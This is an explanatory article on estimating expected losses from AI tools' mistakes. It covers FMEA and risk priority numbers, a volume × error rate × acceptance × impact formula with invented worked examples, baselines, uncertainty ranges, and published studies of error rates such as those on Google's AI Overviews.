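# Quantitative risk models for AI errors: error rate, unchecked acceptance and impact

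## Background on risk as frequency times severity

A quantitative risk model for AI errors estimates how much harm an organisation should expect from an AI tool's mistakes over a given period. Typically, the tool is a chatbot that a company gives to several thousand employees for drafting letters, summarising documents or answering customers' questions. Some of the output will contain mistakes. People will notice some of these, and the rest will lose the company money or time, or do more serious harm. No standard model exists for estimating the total. The parts come from older fields, mainly reliability engineering, which studies how machines and processes fail, and the methods banks use to measure losses from their own mistakes. Both treat the size of a risk as depending on how often something goes wrong and how bad it is when it does.

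### Expected loss

Suppose an online shop sends out 2,000 parcels a year. The carrier loses about one in a hundred, and each lost parcel costs the shop £30 to replace. The shop should expect to lose 20 parcels a year, at a total cost of £600. This is its expected loss, the average number of losses in a period multiplied by the average size of a loss. The carrier may lose 13 parcels one year and 28 another, but over many years the shop's losses will average £600 a year if these figures stay the same.

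Because the result is an amount of money, the shop can compare it with the cost of preventing losses. Tracked delivery at 50p a parcel would cost £1,000 a year, more than all the losses it could prevent. At 10p a parcel it would cost £200 a year, and would pay for itself if it prevented a third of the losses.

Banks also multiply frequency by severity to estimate operational risk. The international bank capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) define operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes fines and legal settlements but excludes damage to reputation. It would cover the loss when a clerk pays the wrong sum because an AI tool misread an invoice, but not a chatbot answer that only embarrasses the bank.

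When the Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors, collected loss data for BIS's *QIS 2* (2001), it wanted each loss recorded as a separate event, along with quarterly indicators of how much business the bank was doing. With both, a bank or its supervisor could estimate the frequency and severity of losses separately and scale past losses to the current level of activity. Separate estimates are useful because a bank may know quite well how often its staff mistype a payment but have very little idea what the worst such mistake would cost.

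An average also hides how large a single loss can be. A warehouse with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a £600,000 fire has the same expected loss as the shop with its parcels, but it could lose far more at once. The earlier Basel II rules therefore treated expected and unexpected losses separately. As the trade-press report *Basel committee clarifies calculation of expected operational risk losses for AMA* explained, a bank could hold capital against unexpected losses alone if it showed its supervisor that it already accounted for the expected ones. The version of the rules in force since January 2023 no longer lets banks use internal models to calculate this capital. The current formula, which BIS sets out, starts from a proxy in the bank's financial statements and adjusts it by the bank's average historical losses. The change concerns the capital that regulators require, so a bank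 can still use frequency and severity to manage its own mistakes.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The closest ancestor of a model for AI errors is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method for listing in advance the ways a product or process can fail and deciding which to address first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the concept to 1949 and traces it to a United States military standard. Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s.

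Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps. A team from several professions picks a process, draws it as a flowchart and writes down what could go wrong at each point, why, and with what effect. The team then gives every failure three scores from 1 to 10:

- severity (S), for how serious the result would be, with 10 for a danger to life;
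- occurrence (O), for how often the failure is likely to happen;
- detection (D), for how hard the failure is to find in time, so that 10 means the existing checks have almost no chance of finding it.

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings (S × O × D) and runs from 1 to 1,000. The team starts with the highest numbers and works down until time or money runs out.

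The occurrence, detection and severity scores are ranks, so their product is not an expected loss, though it resembles one. Occurrence corresponds to the error rate, detection to the chance that an error gets past the checks, and severity to the loss from an error that does.

### Why multiplying ranks misleads

A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Wheeler (2011) objects that multiplication needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, as money and counts have. Temperatures in Fahrenheit have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so dividing 60° by 80° gives a meaningless number. Severity scores are ranks, which have neither equal steps nor a true zero.

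The hospital scale that Shebl and colleagues used shows that scores can be far out of proportion to the quantities they represent. An occurrence score of 5 means one failure every six months and a score of 9 means one every three to four days, so the score less than doubles while the frequency rises about fiftyfold. The table compares two failures with the same detection score and the same risk priority number. The costs, and the assumption that the checks miss one failure in ten, are invented for illustration.

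| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 9 | 5 |
| Occurrence score | 5 | 9 |
| Detection score | 4 | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 180 | 180 |
| Failures per year | 2 | about 104 |
| Failures per year that slip through | 0.2 | about 10.4 |
| Cost of each | €50,000 | €100 |
| Expected loss per year | €10,000 | about €1,040 |

Failure A's expected loss is almost ten times that of failure B. If each instance of failure B cost €5,000 instead of €100, its expected loss would be about €52,000 and the order would reverse. The risk priority number would be 180 in every case, because a severity score of 5 could mean damage of €100 or €5,000.

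Wheeler gives a starker example, from the car industry's manual, of two faults that both score 360. The first makes a vehicle unsafe without warning, affects about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of being found at the design stage. The second spoils the fit and finish of about one vehicle in three and cannot be found at that stage.

Bowles had already listed further faults in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), which Shebl and colleagues illustrate with numbers. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, so 88% of the values from 1 to 1,000 never occur. The effect of a small change in one score also depends on the other two. With occurrence and detection both at 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points. With occurrence at 3 and detection at 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24, although the second change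 may be the difference between an injury and a death.

The scores may also be poor estimates. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams in one English NHS trust analyse the use of two antibiotics, and compared the results with three years of incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This gap shows that even a confident score from an experienced team cannot replace a count. It does not establish which group was right, because only 22 reports qualified for the comparison and an incident database holds only what somebody noticed and recorded.

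A reader who commented under Wheeler's column proposed replacing the severity score with the cost of the failure, and the occurrence and detection scores with probabilities, so that the product becomes an estimated cost. The reader conceded that this is much easier in theory than in practice. Wheeler's own, more modest proposal was to score each aspect from 1 to 5 and write the scores side by side as a three-digit code, which sorts failures by severity first, then by occurrence, then by detection. He also granted that before production, when no data exist, an FMEA can still help a team see whether it has overlooked anything.

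### What the 2019 handbook changed

The car industry adopted an approach closer to Wheeler's. In June 2019 the American and German industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook, and AIAG (2019) announced that tables of "Action Priority" would replace the risk priority number. Before the handbook's release, VDA's quality centre (VDA QMC) had described the same replacement in a brochure, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*.

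Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the scores. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. Barsalou compares two failures that both have an occurrence score of 6 and a risk priority number of 120. The failure with a severity of 10 and a detection score of 2 gets a high priority, while the one with a severity of 2 and a detection score of 10 gets a low priority. The team must either act on a high-priority failure or write down a strong justification for not acting, but it doesn't have to do either for a low-priority one.

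The older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number, according to Quality Digest (2020). Multiplying the scores also remains an option. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, introduced the new method, but Barsalou notes that users may choose either. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a recent hospital study of how tissue specimens travel from the operating theatre to the laboratory, still multiplies the three scores.

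Action priority tables stop a cosmetic fault from ranking level with a lethal one, but an organisation cannot use them to estimate what its AI tool will cost. As Barsalou points out, an action priority ranks actions and does not measure the level of risk. The organisation cannot add up forty "high" ratings or compare them with a reviewer's salary. Both require frequencies and costs in real units.

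### Frequency, severity and detection in AI

Article 3(2) of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the source of many product-safety standards, has a similar definition, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. Neither definition requires multiplying probability by severity. A grid of likelihood against impact, like the one in the British government's National Risk Register, also combines the two.

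Touzet and colleagues argue for quantifying risk where possible, because people can break numbers into parts, add them up and check them against incidents. They also warn that readers tend to trust a precise-looking figure more than its assumptions deserve. Their main complaint about current practice is that AI developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do, which are only inputs to a risk estimate. An error rate is also only an input. Estimating the loss from a tool that is wrong 3% of the time requires knowing what people do with its wrong answers.

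*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on identifying doomed AI projects before they are built, also considers detection, the third FMEA score. The researchers reviewed 774 cases, 261 of which involved harm, and used them to develop seven three-by-three grids. One grid sets the severity of errors against the performance a team can realistically expect. Frequent mild errors may be acceptable, as when a music service suggests a song that the listener skips, and so may rare severe ones. Errors that are both frequent and severe rule the project out. Another grid sets how easily people can detect errors against how much effort it takes to correct them. No grid sets severity directly against ease of detection, but the paper argues in its discussion that a project whose errors are severe and hard to detect needs a comprehensive plan for limiting the damage, while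 mild, obvious errors may need no action. The paper also considers whether a tool adds risk compared with the situation without it.

The grids are based on the researchers' judgement, and cases from incident databases cannot show how common harm is. The grids are useful for getting a team to ask about detection at all. One of the paper's examples of high risk is drafting legal motions with ChatGPT. Invented citations are hard to spot, and a lawyer who checks every citation loses the time the tool saved.

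Furze's *Cost versus Catchability in AI Use*, a practitioner's blog post for educators from August 2026, plots what a problem would cost if it got through against the likelihood that someone would catch it first. The post contains no measurements, but it usefully distinguishes the factors behind each. Cost depends on where the document is going, while "catchability" depends on the output, the reviewer's knowledge, the sources at hand and whether the workflow leaves time for a real review. The same mistake can therefore be harmless in one office and expensive in another.

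### Wrong statements, omissions and automation bias

An AI output can be wrong in two ways. An error of commission is something false or unsuitable in the output, such as an invented court case or a wrong dose. An error of omission is something the reader needed that the output leaves out. Furze's example is a contract without a clause limiting liability. A commercial solicitor who compares the draft clause by clause with the firm's standard contract will notice the gap, but a small-business owner who asked a chatbot for a contract because lawyers are expensive almost certainly won't.

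Omissions are easy to leave out of a risk estimate. In the study by Shebl and colleagues, hospital teams failed to foresee nine reported incidents, seven of which involved doses that patients never received. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reviewer has no sentence to check against a source and has to know from elsewhere what should have been there. An error rate that counts only false statements will be too low for any task where completeness matters.

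Whether a mistake does damage also depends on the person who receives it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It can lead users, too, to make errors of commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing the wrong drug because the software recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a dangerous interaction because the software raised no alert. In both cases, the doctor may have had access to the evidence needed to correct the software.

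FMEA has no separate score for whether anyone checks. Its detection score rates how well a planned control, such as a test or an inspection, finds a failure. On a production line, the inspection takes place because the process requires it. An employee using a chatbot usually decides alone whether to check, and may decide differently from one day to the next. An estimate for AI errors therefore has to include both whether anyone checks and whether a person who checks would find the mistake.

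Two cases that Saxena and colleagues compare show how much the harm from AI errors can depend on whether people check the output. The publisher of the technology site Gizmodo had a bot write entertainment articles and publish them automatically, and they reached readers full of factual errors. The language-learning company Duolingo used a language model to draft sentences for its lessons, and its teaching experts would often keep the best three out of ten. The tasks differ in other respects, and two hand-picked cases prove little about how often review works. But however bad the seven rejected sentences are, they only take up the expert's reading time. Because an error that nobody acts on does no harm through use, a model of AI errors multiplies frequency and severity by the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

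## The basic formula and a worked example

The expected loss from an AI tool's mistakes is the product of four numbers:

Expected loss = N × p × a × L

Volume (N) is the number of outputs that people could act on in a period. The error rate (p) is the probability that an output contains an error that matters for its use. Acceptance of errors (a) is the share of wrong outputs that people use. Impact (L) is the average loss from one escaped error, meaning one still in the work when someone acts on it.

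Take a company whose staff use a chatbot to draft replies to customers. All the figures for this company are invented.

### From outputs to losses

The staff produce 100,000 drafts a month. Test prompts and abandoned drafts don't count towards N, even though they appear in the usage logs, because nobody would act on them.

At an error rate of 4%, 4,000 of the drafts contain an error that matters, such as a wrong refund amount rather than a clumsy greeting. The company can estimate this rate, p, by testing the tool. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) proposed assessing a finished model much as a home inspector assesses a house, with measures that need only the model and its data. Such tests help to estimate p, but they cannot show how many of the 4,000 wrong drafts the staff will send.

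That number depends on whether the staff check and on how well they check. The unchecked share (u) is the share of wrong outputs that users accept without checking. If it is 50%, staff send 2,000 of the wrong drafts without a check. The detection probability (d) is the probability that a check finds an error that is there. If it is 70%, staff find the error in 1,400 of the other 2,000 drafts and miss it in 600. Altogether 2,600 errors escape, which is 65% of the wrong drafts. The general formula is

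a = 1 − (1 − u)d

where (1 − u)d is the share of wrong outputs in which somebody checks and finds the error. If an escaped error costs £40 on average, the expected loss is 2,600 × £40 = £104,000 a month, or £1.04 per draft.

In this example, checking every draft would reduce the cost more than catching every error in the drafts already checked. If the staff never missed an error in the drafts they checked, the 2,000 errors in unchecked drafts would still cost £80,000. If they checked every draft and still found 70% of the errors, 1,200 would escape, at a cost of £48,000. Where a tool acts with no review, u is 100% and a is 1. If a chatbot sent these replies straight to customers, all 4,000 errors would reach them, at a cost of £160,000.

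The formula for a also treats every error that somebody finds as harmless, but a clerk may notice a wrong refund only after the payment has gone out. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint whose method nobody has yet validated, splits a successful catch into three steps: detecting the failure, intervening in time and containing it. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives the share of failures caught successfully, as long as each probability applies only to cases that passed the step before. The share that does no harm may be larger, because a failure that nobody contains can still turn out to be harmless. If the company's staff fixed in time 90% of the errors they found, a would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 68.5%, and the monthly loss would rise to £109,600.

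*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in finance, applies the same reduction to severity instead, which it calculates as the size of the harm multiplied by one minus the chance of detecting and remedying it in time. Either arrangement works, but an organisation that lowers both a and L for the same catch will underestimate its losses.

A risk that is negligible for each output can become likely at high volume. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the chance that one interaction causes harm with the chance that at least one does during a year. Suppose one draft in a million contains a particular serious error that goes undetected. At 1.2 million drafts a year, the company should expect 1.2 such errors annually, and the chance of at least one is about 70% if the errors occur independently.

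### Why each factor is conditional on the one before

The unchecked share, u, is the share of wrong outputs that go unchecked, which can differ a good deal from the share for all outputs. Suppose the company's logs show that staff send 79% of all drafts without checking. They might leave 80% of the correct drafts unchecked but only 50% of the wrong ones, because some errors look odd enough to prompt a check. Using 79% for u would put the loss at about £136,000, almost a third too high. Using the share for all outputs can also understate the loss, because staff may check wrong drafts less often than correct ones if errors cluster in fluent answers on unfamiliar subjects.

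The same care applies to d, which describes only the wrong drafts that staff check. These may be the ones whose errors are easiest to see. If a manager required staff to check every draft, they might find fewer than 70% of the errors in the drafts they previously left unchecked, and the £48,000 estimate would be too low.

Impact is an average over the errors that escape review. If reviewers are good at spotting serious mistakes, the errors they miss will be less serious than average. Srivastava points out that a model that ignores this selection overstates the remaining harm when checks mainly catch harmful failures, and understates it when they mainly catch harmless ones.

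The closest published equivalent of the formula comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, a theoretical preprint. They write the expected loss per decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where F is a failure, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm and A is the level of automation. The vertical bar means "given", so the middle factor is the probability of harm given a failure at that level of automation. They prove that it equals the probability that someone or something acts on a failed output, which corresponds to a. The proof requires that harm never happens without such action and always follows from it. Many wrong letters do no damage, so the second condition is a strong one. The four-factor formula avoids it because L is an average over all escaped errors, including those that turn out to cost nothing.

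Srivastava and Sah also assume that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. They acknowledge that this may be false, for instance if an automated system handles more decisions and so encounters more unusual cases. *R-BED* drops the assumption by making every factor conditional on the whole configured system, including its tools, permissions and controls.

Their worked example is a lender that uses AI to process 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures go through and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review of approvals above $10,000, 15% go through and the expected loss is $225,000. If the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 better off. The inputs are illustrative, and 15% would be hard to achieve. Reviewers would have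 to catch 85% of failures even if they saw all of them, and a larger share of those they see if some fall below the $10,000 threshold. Estimating u and d separately makes this requirement clear.

Srivastava and Sah apply the formula less convincingly to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They divide the loss by an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million and by a 0.9 probability of harm, and infer a failure probability of about 98% per deployment. But an expected loss is an average over many deployments, so the failure probability can't be calculated from one actual loss. A fault that occurs in one deployment in a thousand could have caused the same loss.

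### When the tool gets better

Suppose the company switches to a better model that halves the error rate to 2%. If nothing else changed, the expected loss would halve to £52,000. But users tend to check less when they see fewer mistakes, so suppose the unchecked share rises from 50% to 80%. Users would then accept 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of the errors, or 1,720 of the 2,000 wrong drafts. The expected loss would be £68,800, a fall of 34% instead of 50%.

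In this case the better model reduces the loss even if staff stop checking altogether, because the 2,000 errors would then cost £80,000, less than the original £104,000. Halving p can increase the loss only if a more than doubles, which is impossible if a was already 50% or higher.

A more careful company has more to lose if its staff check less. Suppose its staff checked every draft from the old model and found 70% of the errors, leaving a loss of £48,000. If they too became used to the better model and left 80% of wrong drafts unchecked, the loss would rise to £68,800, even though the new model makes half as many mistakes.

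### Adding up over classes of use

So far every draft has had the same error rate and stakes, but a company's actual use is likely to be mixed. Suppose 95,000 of the monthly outputs are routine replies and 5,000 are high-stakes outputs, such as decisions on insurance claims. The tool errs more often on the high-stakes cases because they are harder, but the staff also check them more carefully. The last column of the table shows the result if the company averages each factor over all 100,000 outputs and then multiplies the averages.

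| | Routine | High-stakes | Averages over all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (N) | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 3% | 10% | 3.35% |
| Acceptance of errors (a) | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| Impact (L) | £5 | £1,000 | £54.75 |
| Escaped errors | 2,280 | 200 | 2,613 |
| Expected loss | £11,400 | £200,000 | about £143,000 |

The true expected loss is £211,400, so multiplying the averages misses almost a third of it. High-stakes outputs make up 5% of the volume but about 8% of the escaped errors, so the £1,000 cost should have a weight of 8% in the average impact. L averages about £85 over escaped errors, and a averages about 74% over wrong outputs. With these two figures, the four factors multiply to £211,400, but the company needs the breakdown by class to calculate them.

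Using averages can also exaggerate the loss. If the tool's error rate were 3% for both classes, the true expected loss would be £71,400, but multiplying the averages would give about £128,000. The safe method is to calculate N × p × a × L for each class of use and add the results. Srivastava notes that expected losses can be added even when errors in different classes are related, provided no loss is counted twice. Whether errors tend to happen together affects how far a bad month can depart from the average, but not the average itself.

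*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety tests for AI, illustrates why volume matters. Claude 3 Haiku (2024) refused 81% of test requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism. These refusal rates are similar, but in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, sexual content accounted for 5.9% of queries and violence or extremism for 0.8%. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives an estimated exposure of about 115 per 10,000 queries for sexual content and 12 for violence or extremism. The researchers warn that WildChat is not a representative sample, so the tenfold gap is only a rough indication.

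*CENTRY* (2026) also defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, and points out that risk is not a fixed property of a model. The same system can carry different risks for different users. A company should therefore create a separate class wherever the error rate, the checking or the stakes differ substantially, but keep each class large enough that it sees enough errors to make an estimate.

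### Subtracting the baseline

People also make mistakes when they do the same work without the tool, and the losses from those mistakes are the baseline. The harm that the tool adds is the expected loss with the tool minus this baseline. Srivastava stresses that this difference can be negative and that it means little unless the organisation states what it is comparing the tool with.

In the original example, with its loss of £104,000, suppose that staff wrote 60,000 replies a month by hand before the rollout. They made a serious mistake in 3% of them, colleagues caught a fifth of the mistakes, and each one they missed cost £40. The baseline loss is then 60,000 × 3% × 80% × £40 = £57,600, so the chatbot adds £46,400 a month. Most of the increase comes from the 40,000 additional replies, which account for £38,400 at the handwritten replies' expected loss of £0.96 each. The remaining £8,000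 comes from the higher expected loss of £1.04 per chatbot draft.

If the company would have had to answer all 100,000 customers anyway, writing the replies by hand would have produced a baseline loss of £96,000, and the tool would add only £8,000. With the better model, errors would still cost the company £68,800 a month, but the added harm would be −£27,200, so the tool would prevent more loss than it causes.

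A very similar calculation appears in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026), which concerns criminals and other attackers who misuse AI, not honest users who receive wrong answers. For each type of attack, the expected harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The researchers subtract the baseline without AI for each type of attack and add up the differences. P takes the place of p × a. In both cases something must go wrong and then get past people's defences before it does harm.

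Their cybercrime estimate includes phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away their passwords. The baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. The researchers assume that a highly capable AI model available to the public would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed. The extra 16 million attempts would cause $19.2 billion of harm. Across ten types of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year, on top of a baseline of $500 billion.

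None of these rows is based on a count of actual attacks. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs, and picked the ten baseline figures to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion. They also left out the harm that defenders prevent by using AI. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from the simpler types of attack, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. An employer makes the same omission if it counts the chatbot's errors but not the human errors that the chatbot avoids.

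### Putting ranges on the inputs

A single figure such as £104,000 doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each input a most likely value and a range that probably contains the true value. The method was developed at SaferAI for serious risks such as cyberattacks, and it relies on experts for these numbers where data are scarce.

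The simplest way to find which input matters most is to vary one at a time across its range while holding the others at their central values. The ranges below are invented, like the rest of the example, but their widths are plausible. The company can count its drafts quite accurately but may have little idea what an escaped error costs.

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected loss across the range |
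|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (N) | 100,000 | 90,000 to 110,000 | £93,600 to £114,400 |
| Error rate (p) | 4% | 2% to 7% | £52,000 to £182,000 |
| Unchecked share (u) | 50% | 30% to 80% | £81,600 to £137,600 |
| Detection probability (d) | 70% | 90% to 50% | £88,000 to £120,000 |
| Impact (L) | £40 | £15 to £120 | £39,000 to £312,000 |

Uncertainty about L matters most here, followed by p. The company would learn more by tracing the cost of a few dozen past mistakes than by counting drafts for another month.

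The loss is about £832,000 with every input at its worst value and about £10,000 with every input at its best, but all five are very unlikely to be at the same extreme together. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a more useful range. It draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each total occurs. If the ranges in the table are 90% intervals, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the inputs vary independently, a rough calculation puts 90% of the results between about £30,000 and £360,000. Their average is about £140,000, well above £104,000, because the high values of L are much further from the centre than the low ones.

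The choice of average matters in Yu and colleagues' estimate that a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users would face a copyright liability of around $10,000 a year. For the cost of a lawsuit, they use about $31,600, the middle of 202 American damages awards on a logarithmic scale. They intend this as a typical award, but expected loss requires the arithmetic mean. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread they report, the mean is about thirteen times as high, and so is the expected liability.

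It is also questionable to assume that p and u are independent for an AI tool, because the unchecked share may rise as the error rate falls. If u is 80% when p is 2%, and 30% when p is 7%, the loss ranges from £68,800 to £142,800. This range is narrower than the one for p alone in the table, because the change in u partly offsets the change in p. A simulation should sample correlated inputs like these jointly.

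In a simulation, an analyst can measure an input's influence by fixing it at different values and seeing how much the distribution of the total changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a version of this method, Borgonovo's delta index, to nine simulated attack scenarios. All four factors in the model contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one factor would have left much of that uncertainty. The inputs were expert estimates, and the result may not apply to office tools.

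Ranges also cannot correct a model that has the wrong structure. Anterola and colleagues used two methods to estimate the chance that one kind of network attack would succeed. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 trials on a simulated corporate network, which gives 60%, but multiplying estimated probabilities for each stage of the attack gives 8.4%. They describe the sevenfold gap as an open question. An organisation that estimates a from u and d can check its estimate in a similar way by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many its staff send.

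How cautious an estimate should be depends on its purpose. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* suggests using the upper end of the range for a harm such as a chatbot prompting self-harm, and mentions the lower end as a way to avoid unnecessary regulation. It is better to apply such caution to the final result than to every input, since five pessimistic inputs produced the unlikely figure of £832,000. The company may not need a precise estimate. If it can tolerate a loss of £200,000 a month and is fairly sure of the other inputs, it only needs to know whether an escaped error costs more than about £77.

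## Estimating how often the tool is wrong

The customer-service example assumed an error rate of 4%. An organisation measuring the rate for its own tool must first decide what to count. The same tool can have an error rate of 3% or 60%, depending on whether the unit is one claim or a whole report, how bad a mistake must be to count, and which tasks people give the tool.

### From claims to documents

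Suppose a tool writes briefings that each contain 30 factual claims, and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong. A briefing is free of errors only if all 30 claims are right. If errors occur independently, the chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%, so 26% of the briefings contain at least one error. For a document with k claims and an error rate of q per claim, the error rate per document is

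p = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 3% | 14% | 60% | 95% |

In practice errors often cluster, because one misread source can make several claims in the same document wrong. A thousand of these briefings would still contain 300 wrong claims on average. But if wrong claims always came in groups of three in the same briefing, they would affect at most 100 briefings instead of 260.

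The model has to use the same unit throughout. If N counts briefings, then p must be the share of briefings with an error that matters, and L the average loss from one wrong briefing. A company that multiplied its number of briefings by the 1% error rate per claim would expect 10 wrong briefings in a thousand instead of 260.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google shows above many of its search results. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them for the New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the newspaper's article as reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

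Webb (2026) describes the procedure on Oumi's behalf in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. The questions came from SimpleQA, a list of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, which OpenAI compiled to test language models. Oumi's software typed each question into Google and took a screenshot of the overview. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the overview contained the right answer, and its own model to judge whether the cited sources supported each claim. The newspaper reports that both rounds were based on 4,326 searches, but Webb's breakdown of the February results covers only 1,609. Oumi analysed only overviews for which it could find the exact passage behind every citation.

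Those 1,609 overviews have at least three error rates:

| What counts as an error | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The overview answers the question wrongly | Overview | 9% |
| The cited passages do not support the claim | Claim | 33% |
| The answer is wrong, or at least one claim lacks support | Overview | 61% |

The 9% covers only the answer to the question asked. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, that overview counts as correct. The other two rates include claims that are missing from the cited passage but may well be true.

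The measured rate of unsupported claims also depends on the questions and the test. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a preprint on overviews for trending searches, found that 11% of 98,020 claims were unsupported, a third of Oumi's rate.

### From an error rate to billions of errors

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and several publications used this figure to convert Oumi's percentage into a total number of wrong answers. TechSpot reported more than 57 million an hour, which matches an error rate of 10% if every search produces an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, calculated 225 billion a year by applying 9% to half of all searches. Over a year, TechSpot's figure comes to more than twice Chandler's.

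| Share of searches with an overview | Error rate | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 62 billion | 7 million |

The share in the last row comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of 55,393 trending queries run in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Trending queries aren't typical of all searches either, so the last row is no more reliable than the others. The three rows differ mainly in N, which should count overviews rather than searches.

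All three totals also depend on overviews being wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. Google disputes this. Its spokesperson told the newspaper that the test contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the two versions. But three points is a third of a 9% error rate, and the reply doesn't address whether the questions are typical of ordinary searches.

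The test questions probably aren't typical of real searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong, which makes them harder than average. On the other hand, a fixed list leaves out recent news. In the newspaper's opening example, a man asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. The error rate for real searches could therefore be lower or higher than 9%.

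A company faces the same problem when a vendor quotes a benchmark score. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without web search, about three times the rate Oumi found for the search product that uses it. The choice of questions can matter as much as the product. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. That is some evidence of how they handle propaganda, but very little evidence of how often they would misread an invoice. NPR did include a baseline, which Oumi's analysis lacks. On the same questions, the chatbots did better than ordinary search results, while AI summaries did worse.

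The published totals correspond to N × p because they count all wrong answers served, including those that nobody believed or used. One overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, a mistake that would not harm most readers. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily*, still classifies the wrong answers as harm because users receive false information.

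### How the standard of error changes the rate

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, shows the effect of the standard more clearly than most studies. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen for difficulty. But the prompts included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add.

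The journalists called an issue significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The first row of the table adds up the counts the report gives for each assistant.

| What counts as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Significant factual inaccuracy | 17% |
| Significant factual inaccuracy or misquotation | 20% |
| Any significant issue, including poor sourcing and missing context | 45% |
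| Any issue, however minor | 81% |

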